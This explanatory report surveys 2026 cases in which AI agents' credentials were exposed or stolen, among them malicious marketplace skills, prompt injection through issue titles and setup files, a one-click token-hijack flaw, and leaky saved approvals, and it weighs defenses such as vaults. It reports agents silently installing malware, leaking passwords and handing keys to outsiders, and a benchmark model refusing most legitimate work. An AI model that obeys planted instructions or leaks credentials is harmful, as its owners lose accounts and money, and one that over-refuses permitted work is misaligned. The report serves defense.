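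Some skills put secrets in the context window by design. Snyk scanned all 3,984 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found 283 (7.1%) with flaws that expose credentials. These were working skills, some of them popular, whose instructions had the agent handle API keys, passwords or credit card numbers as plain text. The rate of careless skills in the SkillsMP sample was 2.6%, but Chen and colleagues counted only those that had also shown signs of a leak when run. Because the counting methods and marketplaces differ, the gap doesn't prove that ClawHub's developers were more careless.

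### How far the sample can be stretched

The 520 affected skills make up about 3.05% of the 17,022 sampled. If the sample is representative, about 5,200 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP were affected in February 2026. The 95% range, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 4,800 to 5,600.

The true number could be higher, because the method must have missed some leaks. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it could not follow a key once the code copied it into another variable. Each sandbox run was limited to two minutes. Developers also copy each other's skills, so 5,200 affected skills does not mean 5,200 separate mistakes.

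The rate may not hold for today's marketplace. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 2.27 million skill files on SkillsMP, about 13 times as many as in February, and nobody has shown that the newer skills leak at the same rate.

Chen and colleagues describe 89.6% of the affected skills as exploitable, meaning that 466 of the 520 exposed a credential through some channel while running. The researchers used fake credentials in those runs. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 did not leak consistently during ordinary tasks and were counted only because they leaked after the researchers planted hostile text. To exploit those 237, an attacker would first have to get hostile text in front of the agent.

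These figures count sandbox demonstrations and carelessly written skills that expose credentials, but no actual thefts. The most serious exposures are probably the 107 skills with credentials written into them, because anyone who reads the public files can copy the credentials without running an agent.

### ClawHavoc

Criminals began using ClawHub within months of OpenClaw's release. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing required only a single instruction file, with no identity verification, so each attempt took an attacker almost no effort.

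The first malicious skill appeared on January 27, 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, counted 28 malicious skills by January 29 and another 386 in a second wave between January 31 and February 2.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked every finding himself (Koi, 2026). They found 341 malicious skills, of which 335 used nearly identical methods and apparently belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Some of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities or automatic updaters, and another 29 had names such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software.

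### Why the counts range from 49 to 1,184

Several other groups audited ClawHub, and their totals differ widely. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, found 49 that were likely malicious.

| Count by | Date | What it covers | Malicious | Total examined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi | February 1 | Skills on ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 |
| Antiy CERT | February 5 | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | 1,184 | Not given |
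| Snyk | February 5 | Skills with a confirmed malicious payload | 76 | 3,984 |
| Koi | February 16 | Skills on ClawHub | 824 | Over 10,700 |
| Zhao and colleagues | April 20 | Skills confirmed by manual review | 627 | 66,157 |
| *ClawdPwned* | Not given | Skills judged likely malicious | 49 | 2,556 |

Antiy's count of 1,184 packages is the largest figure, but it probably counts many skills twice. Antiy attributes 677 packages to an account named hightower6eu, while Zhao and colleagues found 354 malicious skills from that account, and Antiy's own timeline gives the same number for January 31. For the second-largest publisher, the figures are 390 packages and 198 skills. These ratios of almost two to one suggest that Antiy counted different versions of a skill as separate packages. If the other ten publishers had between one and two packages per skill, Antiy's total would be equivalent to about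 610 to 670 skills, close to the 627 in the April audit.

Timing probably explains Snyk's low figure. By February 3, OpenClaw's community had announced that it had removed the malicious skills it knew of. A scan of the live marketplace would miss those skills, but Antiy could still count them because it searched ClawHub's history. *ClawdPwned* may have come before the mass upload of January 31, since it covered about 300 fewer skills than Koi's first audit.

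Koi's count of 824 malicious skills is well above the number Zhao and colleagues confirmed two months later in a much larger collection. Koi may have used a broader definition of "malicious", or the later audit may have missed skills that ClawHub had already deleted.

The malicious share fell from 12% in Koi's first audit to about 1% in April, mainly because ClawHub had grown. Two accounts published 88% of the 627 skills, so these audits largely measure how active a few attackers were. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark built partly from real malicious skills, reaches the same conclusion from 703 examples.

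This kind of audit can't show how many people lost credentials. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one uploader that were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated their download counts.

### Tricking the human or instructing the agent

Most ClawHavoc skills targeted the user. Their documentation claimed that users first had to install a helper program. It told Windows users to download a password-protected archive, whose contents antivirus software could not inspect, and Mac users to paste a command into a terminal. Either step installed malware that collects secrets from the whole computer. The model didn't need to make a mistake, so these were conventional malware attacks that used an agent marketplace to find victims.

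The security company Trend Micro studied 39 skills that overlap heavily with Koi's list and tested what happens when the agent reads such a requirement. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent detected the trick and stopped. With the older GPT-4o, it either installed the fake program without telling the user or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. The malware still needed the user's password, which it requested in a fake dialog box. It copied passwords and private keys from Apple's Keychain but did not copy .env files, where many agents keep their API keys.

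The same sentence can therefore trick a person or instruct an agent, depending on who reads it. This may explain why *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that 91% of malicious skills contained prompt injections. That figure is hard to reconcile with Koi's findings unless it includes skills whose installation steps an agent might follow.

A few skills did the stealing through their own scripts and needed neither trick. One called rankaj posed as a weather tool. Antiy found that its code did fetch forecasts, but also read the .env file in OpenClaw's folder and sent the contents to an outside address. Two skills for a betting market had working search functions, but a line hidden among them gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search.

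Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a later campaign aimed at agents. In early July 2026, an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed them on a directory called skills.sh. The copies were harmless at first and began to accumulate installs. On July 11 the attacker added a setup document with instructions for the agent to download and run a program that steals credentials. The main skill files contained no malicious command, so a reviewer who read only those files would have missed the attack. The agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

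The skills remained available for three more weeks. By August 2, skills.sh showed over 1.7 million installs for the whole family, but this is not a count of people, and Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were. Zenity saw the program collect credentials in its own tests. The same attacker had also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and defenders spotted each within two hours.

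### Why removal fails

ClawHub responded to the February reports by hiding any skill that at least three users had reported. It also added automated scans by its own scanner and by VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. These measures helped, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious or fraudulent skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One contained a file with 22 megabytes of filler, added because many scanners skip very large files. Another company had publicly exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

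Taking a skill off a marketplace also leaves copies elsewhere. Developers share many skills through GitHub, where anyone can make a *fork*, a separate copy of a project under their own account. If the original developer later deletes a key, the forks keep it. Chen and colleagues found that credentials deleted from 107 original repositories were still present in more than 50 independent forks. (They also report that developers fixed 91.6% of these cases, which would be 98 of the 107 skills, so the number of cleaned repositories may be slightly too high.)

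Rotating a leaked key makes it useless in every copy of the project, whereas deleting it from the original only hides it from people who look there.

Malicious code has no equivalent of key rotation, which makes every copy of a leaked key useless. Chen and colleagues traced one payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names, so searching for a known bad name would miss most of the copies. After a malicious skill called bybit-trading was reported, the maintainers banned its publisher and found four remaining forks by searching for its name, but the code continued to spread. That skill fetched its malware from the same server as ClawHavoc. Shutting down the server would have disabled every copy that depended on it, but Unit 42 found it still active more than three months after Koi's report.

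Archived copies also make it harder to tell from the audits when malicious skills were removed. Antiy reported in early February that most of the malicious skills on ClawHub were already gone. When Zhao and colleagues checked ClawHub again on July 15, they could identify only 23 of their 627 malicious skills. Their April collection may have included skills from ClawHub's public archive on GitHub, where Trend Micro found the code of skills that the marketplace had taken down. If so, much of the cleanup happened in February, not between April and July.

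In November 2026, the security company AIR reported that an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular Claude Code skills since July. The fakes worked like the originals but installed a password stealer on Windows. By then the attacker's account no longer existed, but AIR counted 413 forks and 487 affected repositories. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one copy was still listed on skills.sh on November 29, with passing results from three security scanners.

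## Agent keys taken without any injected text

Most ClawHavoc skills tricked the user instead of the model. Outsiders have also reached agents' credentials in several other ways without manipulating a model, and some agents have leaked their owners' passwords without an attacker. Published lists and news reports often group these cases with prompt injection.

### Control pages open to the internet

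An OpenClaw owner can manage the agent through a web page with settings and a chat window. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched the internet for these pages and found hundreds that strangers could open. MITRE (2026), the US nonprofit that maintains the CVE catalogue, dates the finding to January 25. Through these pages, strangers could read the configuration file, which gave access to credentials for various connected applications. They could also give the agent orders through the chat window, which led to full control of the container it ran in.

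Here the configuration file was enough to get the key, whereas the METR attacker had to ask an agent for it. MITRE describes a researcher's access and no criminal use, so the finding is an exposure.

An X user called fmdz ran a similar scan at about the same time and counted 954 instances with an open gateway port, in countries including the United States, China and Germany. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports that many of them had no login. The rest presumably had one, so probably not all 954 had readable keys.

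### A link that gave away control of the agent

CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in OpenClaw's control page that let an attacker take over an agent when its owner opened a link. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The link opens the owner's control page and gives it the address of a gateway, which is really the attacker's server.
2. The page connects to that address without checking it or asking the owner.
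3. While connecting, the page sends the stored gateway token, so the attacker now has it.
4. The attacker uses the token to connect to the owner's real gateway, loosens its restrictions and runs commands.

Owners who set the gateway to accept connections only from their own computer were still exposed, because the browser that made the connection was on that computer. The model took no part in sending the token, so it had no chance to refuse.

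Steinberger fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on January 30. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives its severity as 8.8 out of 10. The public entry followed on February 1, and NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) links to write-ups by two security companies, depthfirst and Ethiack. The case is a demonstration, and CISA recorded on February 3 that a working proof of concept existed, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). CISA made that assessment 40 hours after the entry appeared, so it does not cover any later attacks on owners who had not updated.

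Check Point Research demonstrated a different flaw of this kind in Claude Code. A project can include a settings file that applies to everyone who copies the project. Anyone allowed to change the project can edit that file, and the researchers found that a malicious version could run commands on a colleague's computer and expose Claude Code's API key. Claude Code applies the settings itself, so the attacker doesn't need to influence the model's output.

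### Files copied by ordinary malware

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords and other secrets from an infected computer and sends them to criminals. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that one had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The files included the main settings file with the gateway token, the private key that identifies the owner's device to OpenClaw, and the agent's memory files.

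This theft is confirmed because Hudson Rock obtained the stolen files, but it involved one machine. Hudson Rock does not report that anyone used the credentials. The thief could use the gateway token to connect from another computer only if the victim's gateway accepted outside connections.

The malware had no component made for OpenClaw and was collecting many kinds of sensitive file, so Hudson Rock's description of the theft as a milestone in the development of infostealers seems too strong. However, Hudson Rock writes that the malware searched for folder names "like .openclaw". If .openclaw itself was on the malware's list, someone had already thought of OpenClaw as a target. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write dedicated tools for stealing agents' files, as they have for browsers.

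### Moltbook's 1.5 million tokens

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on OpenClaw. Its founder said he had left all of the coding to AI. In late January 2026, O'Reilly and researchers at the security company Wiz independently found that Moltbook's entire database was open to the public.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces this to missing access rules on Moltbook's database. Moltbook's website contained a key to the database, which is normal for the database service it used and safe if the site's owner also sets rules for which records a visitor may see. Moltbook had set none, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in the database.

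Moltbook's database held 1.5 million tokens, each of which let its holder post as one of the agents but not get into the mailbox or computer of the agent's owner. The tokens belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each, because Moltbook did nothing to stop people from registering agents in bulk. The more valuable secrets were in 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained OpenAI keys in plain text. Wiz does not say how many keys there were, so the 1.5 million figure is a poor measure of how many useful keys a thief could have taken.

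Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes and finished the last one less than three hours after Wiz reported the problem. After the first two rounds, strangers could still edit posts, and Fortune (2026) points out that an attacker could have used this access to plant instructions for the agents that read the site. That would have been prompt injection, but an attacker didn't need it to get the keys in the database.

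The incident counts as an exposure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the data before the fix. This is only mildly reassuring, because the published details come from the researchers and Moltbook did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

### Composio, where one count doubled the confirmed thefts

Composio connects agents to services such as GitHub and Gmail, and stores the tokens that let the agents act for their users. A single break-in can therefore expose the accounts of many companies' customers. On May 21, 2026, Composio disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its internal systems.

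Composio (2026) reports that the intruder tried many attacks generated with a language model until one gave access to an internal "agentic tool" that monitored Composio's systems. The intruder used this tool to reach the software that repairs faulty connections, and eventually ran code in the environment where customers' agents use their tools. Composio also reports that the intruder compromised some employees' Gmail tokens and used emailed login links to enter other systems.

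The leaked connections that Composio lists total 5,042, including 5,001 to GitHub. Some of the others were Composio's own test accounts. Composio states that the GitHub tokens were compromised, so these are confirmed thefts. It also found 5,241 API keys in a temporary store that the intruder "likely had access to", so those keys were exposed but not confirmed stolen. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) counts both the GitHub tokens and the API keys as stolen, for a total of 10,242 credentials, about twice the number that Composio confirmed.

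Composio deleted every Composio API key created before the evening of May 22, and warned that this would break the projects of customers who had not replaced theirs. It could not do the same for most of the keys that users had copied in from other services. Hyperagent, an agent company that uses Composio, told its users to replace those keys themselves. Its *Composio Security Incident* (2026) warns that disconnecting a service in Hyperagent removes the credential there but doesn't cancel it at the service. Hyperagent had no confirmation that anyone had misused its users' tokens. Mintlify, another Composio customer, replaced credentials as a precaution and found no sign of a compromise.

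### LiteLLM's poisoned releases

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Some agent frameworks install it automatically, so an agent's owner may have it without knowing. In March 2026, attackers stole the credentials used to publish LiteLLM and released two versions that stole credentials from the people who installed them.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the company believes the first theft happened. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran and updated automatically. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, so the altered scanner could read them.

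The first poisoned version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and the second soon afterwards. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials, and sent what they found to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's. The second version ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM, according to a report by the security company Endor Labs reproduced in *2026-03-25 AI创业新闻* (2026). The same report attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

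FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned". Hundreds of bots also filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the author's accounts as well.

The theft of the publishing credentials is confirmed, but the route through Trivy is LiteLLM's current understanding. The number of users who lost keys is unknown. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites 95 million downloads in the previous month, an average of about 88,000 every 40 minutes. That figure includes every version of LiteLLM and many automated downloads, so it shows the scale of the risk but can't be used to estimate the number of victims. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected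 because it was pinned to an older version.

At LiteLLM, as at Cline, a less trusted job gave the attackers a way to reach the publishing credentials, but LiteLLM's job ran a conventional program, not an AI agent.

### Leaks with no attacker present

A coding assistant leaked passwords during a routine code review with no attacker involved. Udinmwen reports that the leak included production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system, and that the agent had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. The incident is an exposure, since there is no report that an outsider took the passwords. The agent "confessed" to the leak, but this is weak evidence by itself because a model can describe its own actions wrongly.

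A much larger group of accidental leaks comes from the way Claude Code saves approved commands. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks Claude to look something up in a database. Claude proposes a command that contains the database password, and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the whole command, including the password, in a settings file in the project's folder. If the developer later publishes the folder on GitHub with that file, anyone can read the password.

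In November 2026, the security company Apiiro searched GitHub for these files. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. Those 1,122 files held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives the 1,122 files in its headline but 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories in its summary, probably because Apiiro extended its search. These are all exposures, and Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, though one company it warned confirmed that its key had been live.

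A smaller scan in the spring had already found the problem. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of about 46,500 software packages contained the file, and that 33 of those files, in 30 packages, held live credentials.

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, responded that the file is meant to stay on the developer's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it sets Git, the software that tracks a project's changes, to ignore it, so Cherny concluded that developers had created and added these copies by hand. But in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a change to the file listed Claude as a co-author, which Apiiro takes to mean that Claude often adds the file itself. The label doesn't prove who decided to include the file, but it makes Cherny's explanation unlikely to cover every case. The Git setting also applies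 only to one user's computer and has no effect on a file that is already in the project.

Cherny recommended Claude Code's auto mode, which does not need a list of approved commands. When a reader pointed out that auto mode can still prompt the user about a sensitive command and cause the same leak, he replied "good catch". He named basic secret scanning among the fixes Anthropic planned to try. Users had reported the problem in August 2025, but a bot closed their report in January after 60 days without activity.

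A more capable model would not fix this leak. Cornelißen reports that Apiiro reproduced it with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and that Claude Code was the only one of 16 coding agents that saved the full command by default.

### A test for sorting the cases

These cases differ from prompt injection because the key would have been lost even if the model had ignored every outside instruction. This is clearly true of Moltbook, the infected OpenClaw machine and the saved passwords. It is not true of Cline, where the attack began when Claude obeyed an issue title. The METR theft involved no hidden text, but it also falls outside the group because the agent handed over its key at an outsider's request.

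Published summaries often fail to distinguish credential theft that uses injected text from theft that doesn't. MITRE's review of OpenClaw covers four cases from January 25 to February 3. A poisoned skill and a malicious web page worked by giving the model instructions, while the open control pages and CVE-2026-25253 could expose credentials without doing so. Yet MITRE lists prompt injection among the techniques common to its investigations, and uses the same description, about injected instructions, for both prompt injection and attacks through a visited website. The Decoder goes further, concluding that Moltbook's open database and tests of injected text against OpenClaw both show prompt injection to be the core problem, although the database was open whether or not agents resisted injection.

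The test gives no clear answer for Composio because the company did not explain in its notice how the intruder gained access to the internal agentic tool. The intruder could have used an ordinary software flaw or text that the tool's model obeyed. If it was text, the 5,001 GitHub tokens belong with the prompt-injection thefts and would far outnumber the credentials taken from Cline.

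## What the cases share in route, timing and remedy

To steal an agent's credential, an outsider needs three things: a place to insert text, code or a request; a secret that can be reached from there; and a way to get the secret out. Most of the cases so far fit this pattern, whether or not the attack manipulated a model. The last cases to compare are two flaws in coding tools and a break-in at a key store.

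According to GitGuardian, the Claude Code flaw that Check Point reported, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious project change the setting for where Claude Code sends its requests, so that they went to the attacker's server with the API key. Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code, had a similar weakness. A settings file in a project could start a program chosen by the attacker, and that program inherited the developer's live AWS credentials. The security company Wiz disclosed this flaw in June 2026, and Amazon has fixed it.

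The break-in was at OpenCode, which makes another coding agent. Its optional hosted service, Console, stores a team's model keys and uses them to call the model providers for the team's members, so the members never see the keys. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), an intruder reached an old system on the night of October 16 and may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of Console's users. Some users reported charges for usage that was not theirs, and one put his losses at $1,700. OpenCode has not said that anyone copied or used a key, so the case counts here as an exposure.

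| Case | Entry point | Who could write there | Secret reached | Way out | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kukuy's email | The agent's inbox | Anyone with the address | SSH private key | Presumably an email | Demonstration |
| Cline | An issue title | Any GitHub user | Publishing token | A connection from the release job | Confirmed theft |
| Guan's three agents | Issues and pull requests | Any GitHub user | API keys and GitHub tokens | Comments, logs and a code change | Demonstration |
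| GitLost | An issue | Any GitHub user | A private file, no key | A public comment | Demonstration |
| METR | The agent's control page | Anyone who found it | Model API key | The agent's answer | Confirmed theft |
| Careless skills | Messages or content the agent reads | Anyone who could supply either | Keys printed by scripts | The agent's answer | Exposure |
| ClawHavoc | A skill listing | Holders of a week-old GitHub account | Secrets on the owner's computer | Malware's own connection | Exposure, no victim count |
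| Open OpenClaw pages | The control page | Anyone who found it | API keys and bot tokens | The page itself | Exposure |
| OpenClaw link flaw | A link | Anyone who could get the owner to open it | Gateway token | The owner's browser | Demonstration |
| Claude Code settings | A project file | Anyone whose project the developer opened | Anthropic API key | Claude Code's own requests | Demonstration |
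| Amazon Q settings | A project file | Anyone whose project the developer opened | AWS credentials | A connection from the launched program | Demonstration |
| Moltbook | An open database | Anyone | Agent tokens and some OpenAI keys | The database itself | Exposure |
| Infected OpenClaw machine | Malware on the computer | Whoever spread the malware | Gateway token and device key | Malware's upload | Confirmed theft |
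| LiteLLM | An altered security scanner | Whoever had tampered with it | Publishing credentials | Not given | Confirmed theft |
| Composio | An internal monitoring tool | Not given | 5,001 GitHub tokens | Not given | Confirmed theft |
| OpenCode Console | An old internal system | Not given | Model API keys | Not given | Exposure |

Attackers seldom needed special access to begin. In many of these cases, a free account, an email address or a web page's URL was enough.

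The secrets were often unnecessary for the task. An agent that reads email does not need an SSH key, and Cline's issue-sorting job did not need a publishing token, so an owner can move such credentials elsewhere. But an agent framework cannot run without access to its model. METR and the projects exposed to Guan's attack on Claude therefore needed a way to provide that access without leaving a reusable key within the agent's reach.

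### How long each stage took

"Five minutes" describes how fast Kukuy got a key out of an agent. It doesn't describe how long a thief would take to find the agent, or how long the key would work afterwards. Four intervals separate these:

- **Opening to theft** runs from the moment an outsider could reach the secret to the moment someone took it.
- **Theft to use** ends when the thief first tries the credential.
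- **Use to detection** ends when somebody recognizes the misuse.
- **Detection to revocation** ends when the credential stops working.

| Credential | Opening to theft | Theft to use | Use to detection | Detection to revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline's npm token | About 39 to 44 days, inferred | About 14 to 19 days, inferred | 14 minutes, by an outside company | Just under 8 hours |
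| METR's model key | Probably several days at most | Not given | About three weeks | Not given |
| LiteLLM's publishing credentials | Not given | Not given | At most about 40 minutes | Not given |
| OpenCode users' keys | Not given | No confirmed use | No confirmed use | Left to each user |
| Planted AWS credentials | Not given | 10 seconds | Alert on first use | Not applicable |

The inferred figures for Cline assume that the thief took the token between January 29, when the first nightly job ran after issue 8904, and February 3, the date of the last suspicious failure that Khan found. Someone may also have tested the token before using it to publish on February 17. The eight-hour figure for revocation understates Cline's delay, which was eight days counting from February 9, when Cline learned that the token was exposed.

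The demonstrations cover only the end of the first interval. The journalist's agent sent out the fake bank statement about a minute after his email, but he had built the agent and knew where to write, which a stranger would have had to find out first. Cline's attacker faced a different delay because the next scheduled release job was about 22 hours after the issue opened.

A thief can use a stolen key within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thefts of AWS credentials planted on decoy machines. The credentials were real enough to raise an alarm when used but had no permission to do anything. On two days during late August and early September 2026, an automated visitor took credentials and tried them about ten seconds later on Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. It had also looked for the files where Claude Code, Cursor and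 other AI tools keep their settings. One person may have been behind both runs, so they don't establish how quickly most thieves act.

Replacing keys every night would not have helped much because, as hrbrmstr points out, a key stolen at nine in the morning would still have worked for most of a day.

Detection times vary far more, probably because they depend on who can see the misuse. An altered release of Cline or LiteLLM appears in a public registry, where several security companies scan new packages. The thief in the METR case sent requests to a model provider under METR's name, so only METR and the provider could see them, and METR was used to heavy traffic.

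### The cost of a day's delay

The thief in the METR case used credits worth about $600,000 at commercial prices over three weeks. If use was even over 21 days, that was about $28,600 a day. An alert followed by revocation after one day would have limited the loss to about that amount, less than 5% of the total. If the alert had arrived on a Friday evening and nobody had read it until Monday morning, the delay would have added roughly $71,000.

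METR has published no daily figures, so it is an assumption that usage was the same every day. If usage had grown steadily from nothing, the first day would have cost about $1,400, but usage would have taken longer to reach the level that triggers an alert. The first day would have cost about $56,000 if usage had started high and fallen steadily to nothing.

A spending alert on the individual key would probably have shortened this theft more than any other single change to METR's monitoring. METR runs very large experiments, so $28,600 might not stand out in its total spending, but the theft would have been much easier to notice on a key used only by one researcher's personal server. The Hacker News recommends giving each tool its own key and setting a limit or alert with the provider.

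The limit also has to cover requests sent directly to the provider. OpenCode Console lets teams set budgets, but it counts only the requests that pass through Console. A thief who has copied the key can bypass Console and its budget.

Spending alerts don't catch the misuse of many credentials, because those credentials can be used without incurring a charge. For example, a thief who logs in with Kukuy's SSH key or publishes a package with Cline's token generates no bill.

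### Replacing a key and checking that it worked

Verified rotation would have prevented the altered Cline release, because a test would have shown that the supposedly revoked npm token still worked. Under Cline's new rule, staff can also match the credential's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, to confirm they deleted the right one.

Deleting a key from OpenCode's Console similarly removes only Console's copy. The key stays valid at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google until the owner revokes it there. The owner then has to update every program that used the old key, which may be why people put off revoking it.

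Rotating a stolen key depends on somebody suspecting the theft. It would not have shortened METR's three weeks, because nobody knew a key needed replacing, and it does not undo what a thief has already done with the key. It also works badly if the thief has another way in, as METR's attacker did with the added SSH key.

### Relying on the model to refuse

Owners need these remedies partly because they can't yet count on models to protect credentials. *CredLeakBench*, a test published in October 2026, presents agents with phishing attempts and records how often they leak credentials and how often they wrongly refuse legitimate work. It reports that every model leaked credentials, with leak rates from 19.9% to 76.7% in tasks that directed the agent to log in.

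Agents allowed to decide whether to log in leaked less, but mostly at the expense of legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of legitimate tasks it refused rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

Nearly every model leaked credentials most often when the warning sign was a website without an encrypted connection. A few lines of ordinary code can recognize such a site and block the login every time, which seems better than relying on the model's judgment.

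The benchmark tests phishing, in which a false site or message asks for credentials. It doesn't measure how often hidden instructions would make an agent search a disk for keys, so its rates don't apply to attacks like Cline's.

### A vault that uses the key for the agent

A stronger approach is to give the model and its programs no credentials to leak, as in Corvic Security Vault, a product that Kenney and colleagues tested on September 27, 2026. In the vault, each outside service has a *connector*, a record that contains the service's name and login method. The agent's code receives only the connector's name, and the vault adds the credential later.

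The researchers ran two experiments, each with one connector, and wrote down the expected result of every check beforehand. They used the GitHub login as a control, because a sandbox with no internet connection would also leak nothing. The login worked even though the agent's code held no credential.

The researchers searched for the credential in places where it should not be, and they sent a request to OpenAI while the GitHub connector was attached. The request failed for lack of a login, so the vault had not sent GitHub's credential to the wrong company. They also tried two addresses from which programs on Google's or Amazon's cloud can often obtain the machine's credentials. Both requests timed out after six seconds.

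All 16 security checks had the expected result, but the other connector failed to fetch data from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database. FRED requires the key in the web address. Someone had set the vault to put it elsewhere in the request, so FRED rejected the call. No secret leaked, but the mistake shows that a central store can keep a credential safe and still send it incorrectly.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that 16 checks can establish little. They did not repeat the checks to look for variation, and they left out several likely weak points, including how the vault encrypts keys and how it separates one customer from another. They also did not test what happens when a permitted service redirects a request to another address, which could send the credential there too.

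A working vault would have broken several of the chains in the table. Careless skills could not have printed tokens, because their scripts would never have received them. Amazon Q's malicious program would have inherited no AWS credentials. Kukuy's email would not have obtained a private key, provided the owner had removed the original file. To protect the METR key, the vault would also have had to cover the model service, a setup Kenney and colleagues did not test.

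OpenCode Console did cover model services. Team members never saw the keys, but the keys were stored in one place, so the intruder who breached the Console may have reached many of them at once. Composio's customers faced the same problem. A vault makes a leak less likely, but a single leak can expose many more keys. The breach did not affect OpenCode's desktop and command-line programs, which keep keys on the user's own machine.

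Some products scan for secrets instead of moving them. GitGuardian sells a tool that scans an agent's prompts and commands and blocks any that contain a credential. It also scans what a command prints, but only after the command has run, and then alerts the developer. Printed output was the most common leak that Chen and colleagues found in careless skills, so the tool, as described, would report that leak but might not keep the key from the model.

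### Using the access without having the key

Hiding a key in a vault protects the key itself, but the agent can still use it, and an attacker may want only the access it provides. When the agent sends GitHub a request, the vault attaches the credential and GitHub checks that it is valid. Neither step establishes whether the request began with the owner or with a stranger's bug report.

Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program that has some authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. GitLost is a clear example because the agent posted a private file without ever revealing a credential. According to GitGuardian, adding the word "Additionally" was enough to get past GitHub's safeguards.

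If an attacker never sees the key itself, fixing the vulnerability ends the attack. But the attacker who stole Cline's key could still publish eight days after Cline had removed the vulnerable agent.

Kenney and colleagues tried to estimate the risk that remains with a vault by scoring eight threats for likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25. In their judgment, a vault reduces the risk from a key pasted into a chat from 25 to 4. The risk from a connector with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because its token keeps those permissions, such as the ability to delete files. They name excessive permissions and indirect prompt injection as the two threats that a vault reduces least, but their score for injection falls from 25 to 12, a bigger drop than for four of the other seven threats. Since the scores are opinions, the discrepancy is mainly a reason to measure the effect,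 and the researchers propose running a standard injection test against a vault.

They recommend adding a checkpoint outside the model that would check each action against fixed rules about the service, operation, records and amount of data involved. Such a rule could let an agent comment on issues in one project but block every request to read another project, even if the model had been misled.

### Credentials that expire and permissions that stop short

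The thief in the Cline attack waited at least two weeks before using the stolen token. A credential valid for a single job would have expired by then, which would have stopped the attack as it was carried out. Cline now publishes to npm with such credentials and keeps no long-lived npm tokens.

But the attacker's code was running inside the release job, which was allowed to publish, so it could have published an altered version from there. That version might have been harder to detect, because it could have carried a genuine proof of origin. StepSecurity raised the alarm partly because version 2.3.0 lacked the usual proof. Cline's other change, removing the shared cache from jobs that hold publishing credentials, is therefore at least as important.

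Expiry also does little against a fast thief. The planted AWS credentials that someone tried within ten seconds were temporary ones.

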